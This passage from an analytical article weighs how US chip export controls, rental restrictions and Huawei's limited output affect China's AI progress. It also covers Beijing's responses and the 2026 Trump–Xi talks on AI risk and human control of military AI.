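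These shares give a rough idea of what stricter enforcement could achieve. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Cutting off every rented and smuggled chip would remove nearly 45 per cent of China's supply and add just under three months to the American lead, less than half of what distillation seems to be worth. That fits a forecast, reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), that the gap could grow to nine months. But chips already in China would keep working, and the loss would fall unevenly, since a company that rents most of its compute could lose far more than three months.

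### China without the controls

It is harder to say where China would be if Washington had never restricted chips. *Why America wins*, AI Futures Project's defence of its forecast of a race to superintelligence, offers one of the few estimates. It tentatively estimates that Chinese companies pay about 60 per cent more for compute than they would without the controls. On the scale above, a company that could buy 60 per cent more compute with the same money would gain about two months.

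Two months is a small gain from a policy that has strained relations for four years, though the true figure could be higher or lower. The estimate seems to date from 2025, before Washington restricted renting chips. It also assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls, when they might have bought many more chips if the best ones had been openly available. But Chinese companies spent only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and lifting the controls would not have closed that gap. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that both the controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese laboratories back.

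AI Futures Project still calls for much stricter enforcement. It expects this to turn a slight American lead that vanishes by 2030 into a strong one that lasts past 2035. Its writers say they worry most about AI that does not do what people intend, and they would prefer an international agreement to a race.

### What Chinese companies can buy and make

Chinese executives say their companies are short of compute. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would slip. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Executives have some reason to blame Washington for disappointing products, but admitting a shortage could scare off investors, which makes their claims more believable.

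The smaller laboratories are in more trouble. Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that the new American rule could delay it to early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and fears the gap could grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas data centres. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The sources are anonymous, and they blame safeguards against distillation as well as the rule. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan thinks losing distilled data slows the small updates between major releases, while losing compute hurts the huge training runs behind a new flagship.

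Huawei cannot fill the gap yet. Feith, who signed the June 2026 chip letter, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the United States' 6.9 million. Feith favours tight controls, but the signs from China's factories also suggest that its chipmakers are behind. SMIC still cannot make the most advanced chips, largely because it struggles to get the tools that the MATCH Act would restrict further. CXMT has started making a type of memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of what it produces is usable.

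Domestic chips are taking over the Chinese market. Huawei had a fifth of it in 2025, double its share two years earlier, and the bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of the country's AI processors by 2028. These figures are consistent with Nvidia's warning about a protected market, but a domestic company's share rises whenever foreign chips disappear, even if it makes no more chips than before. Huawei remains far behind on output and quality, which are better measures. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be a "critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

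Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell. After the Trump administration let H20 sales resume in 2025, China restricted imports of them. It has in effect blocked the H200 as well, though Washington had approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. Some H200s have still got through, and a university close to the Chinese military reportedly bought some in October (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026)). But Beijing was prepared to let its companies go short so that they would buy Chinese chips, which makes it harder to keep China dependent by selling to it. A critic of the controls can answer that Beijing began to distrust American chips only after Washington started restricting them. Both could be true, in which case lifting the controls now would not undo the damage.

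### What Beijing says it wants

Transformer found little sign of a race for AGI in China's public plans, which is some evidence that the controls did not push China into one. Chan says the AI+ Initiative and the 2017 national plan are meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, research and public services. He adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI too, and their plans are less likely to be public.

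Company leaders talk more as if they are in a race. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won’t take that long". But such confidence is common in the industry and isn't evidence of what the government would pay for. By November, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang was telling the state newspaper Global Times that the gap with the best American models could last for quite some time. He said in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* that China could keep pace, or even do better, at making practical AI cheap and widely available. He may have been making the best of a chip shortage, but his view also matches the government's plans from before the shortage got worse.

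Chinese participants in safety talks have said little publicly about how the controls have affected their work. At the first formal talks on AI between American and Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. The complaint at the Shanghai meeting in 2025 was about American language, not chips. Separately, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly began using the Frontier Model Forum, which they had founded with Microsoft to advance safety research, to share information about Chinese distillation. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai points out that this was not part of the forum's stated purpose. A Chinese researcher could reasonably become warier of an American safety organisation that also helps its members fend off Chinese competitors.

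Beijing's official response to the 2026 bills was angry but conventional. When senators agreed in July to put the three chip bills into the defense bill, the Chinese embassy said it rejected "negative content about China" in the draft and accused Washington of weaponising trade and technology, Chow reported. In August China tightened export controls on drones and their parts, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American entities on a countermeasures list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a reply to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies, so the chip bills were at most one cause.

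The day after BIS announced the November rule on remote access, the Chinese commerce ministry issued a sharper warning. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, in a statement printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later, the ministry extended a pause on its own export controls on gallium, germanium and other materials that chipmakers need, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The earlier pause lasted a year, while this one runs for only two months, so Beijing can soon use the threat again.

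None of these measures made Chinese AI more dangerous. They targeted trade, as government retaliation usually does, and they do not show whether officials privately told laboratories to hurry or to spend less time on safety. The critics' fear depends on those private decisions, about which there is little public evidence.

### Talks between the two governments

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI took up more of the agenda as the year went on. The May summit in Beijing led to a Board of Trade. By the end of the September summit in Washington, the two governments had also agreed to talk about AI risks and to extend their trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

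The September agreement set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text had "AI". In both, the governments promise only to exchange views on risks and benefits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

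The talks continued the following week despite new chip controls. On Monday 16 November BIS announced its rule on remote access, and on Tuesday China threatened to retaliate. On Thursday, the day the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's official news agency gave a broader account that touched on loss of control, in which Xi said the two countries should make sure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

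That week is the best evidence against the claim that tight controls make cooperation impossible. Supporters of the controls can even argue that China talks because it is behind and wants something. But Washington was not taking a consistently hard line. H200 sales had been legal since the start of the year, and Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits before the summit, telling reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports both remarks and adds that China's account of the meeting did not mention AI chips.

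Critics can therefore say that the talks survived because Trump kept the controls loose and raised the prospect of more chip sales. Supporters can reply that Beijing was refusing the H200 anyway, so permission to buy it was a minor concession. Both governments also had other reasons to keep meeting, including the trade truce and the materials that American chipmakers buy from China. China attended the Geneva talks under Biden's tighter controls, so looser controls were not necessary to get a meeting, but those talks produced no agreement. The timing doesn't show whether the controls gave Washington leverage or hindered the talks.

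The content of the talks does not settle the question either. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi, he told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi had argued in July that developing AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". China has fewer chips and an obvious interest in rules that would bind the leading country, so Xi's preference for cooperation does not prove that he fears AI more than Trump does.

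The defense bill would be a cleaner test. If its ban on Blackwell sales becomes law, the Chinese government would have less reason to keep talking, assuming it was talking mainly in the hope of getting those chips. The two presidents plan to meet again in Miami in December. The trade truce ends on 10 January, China's pause on its mineral controls ends on 27 January, and data centres that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies need American permission to continue after 17 February.
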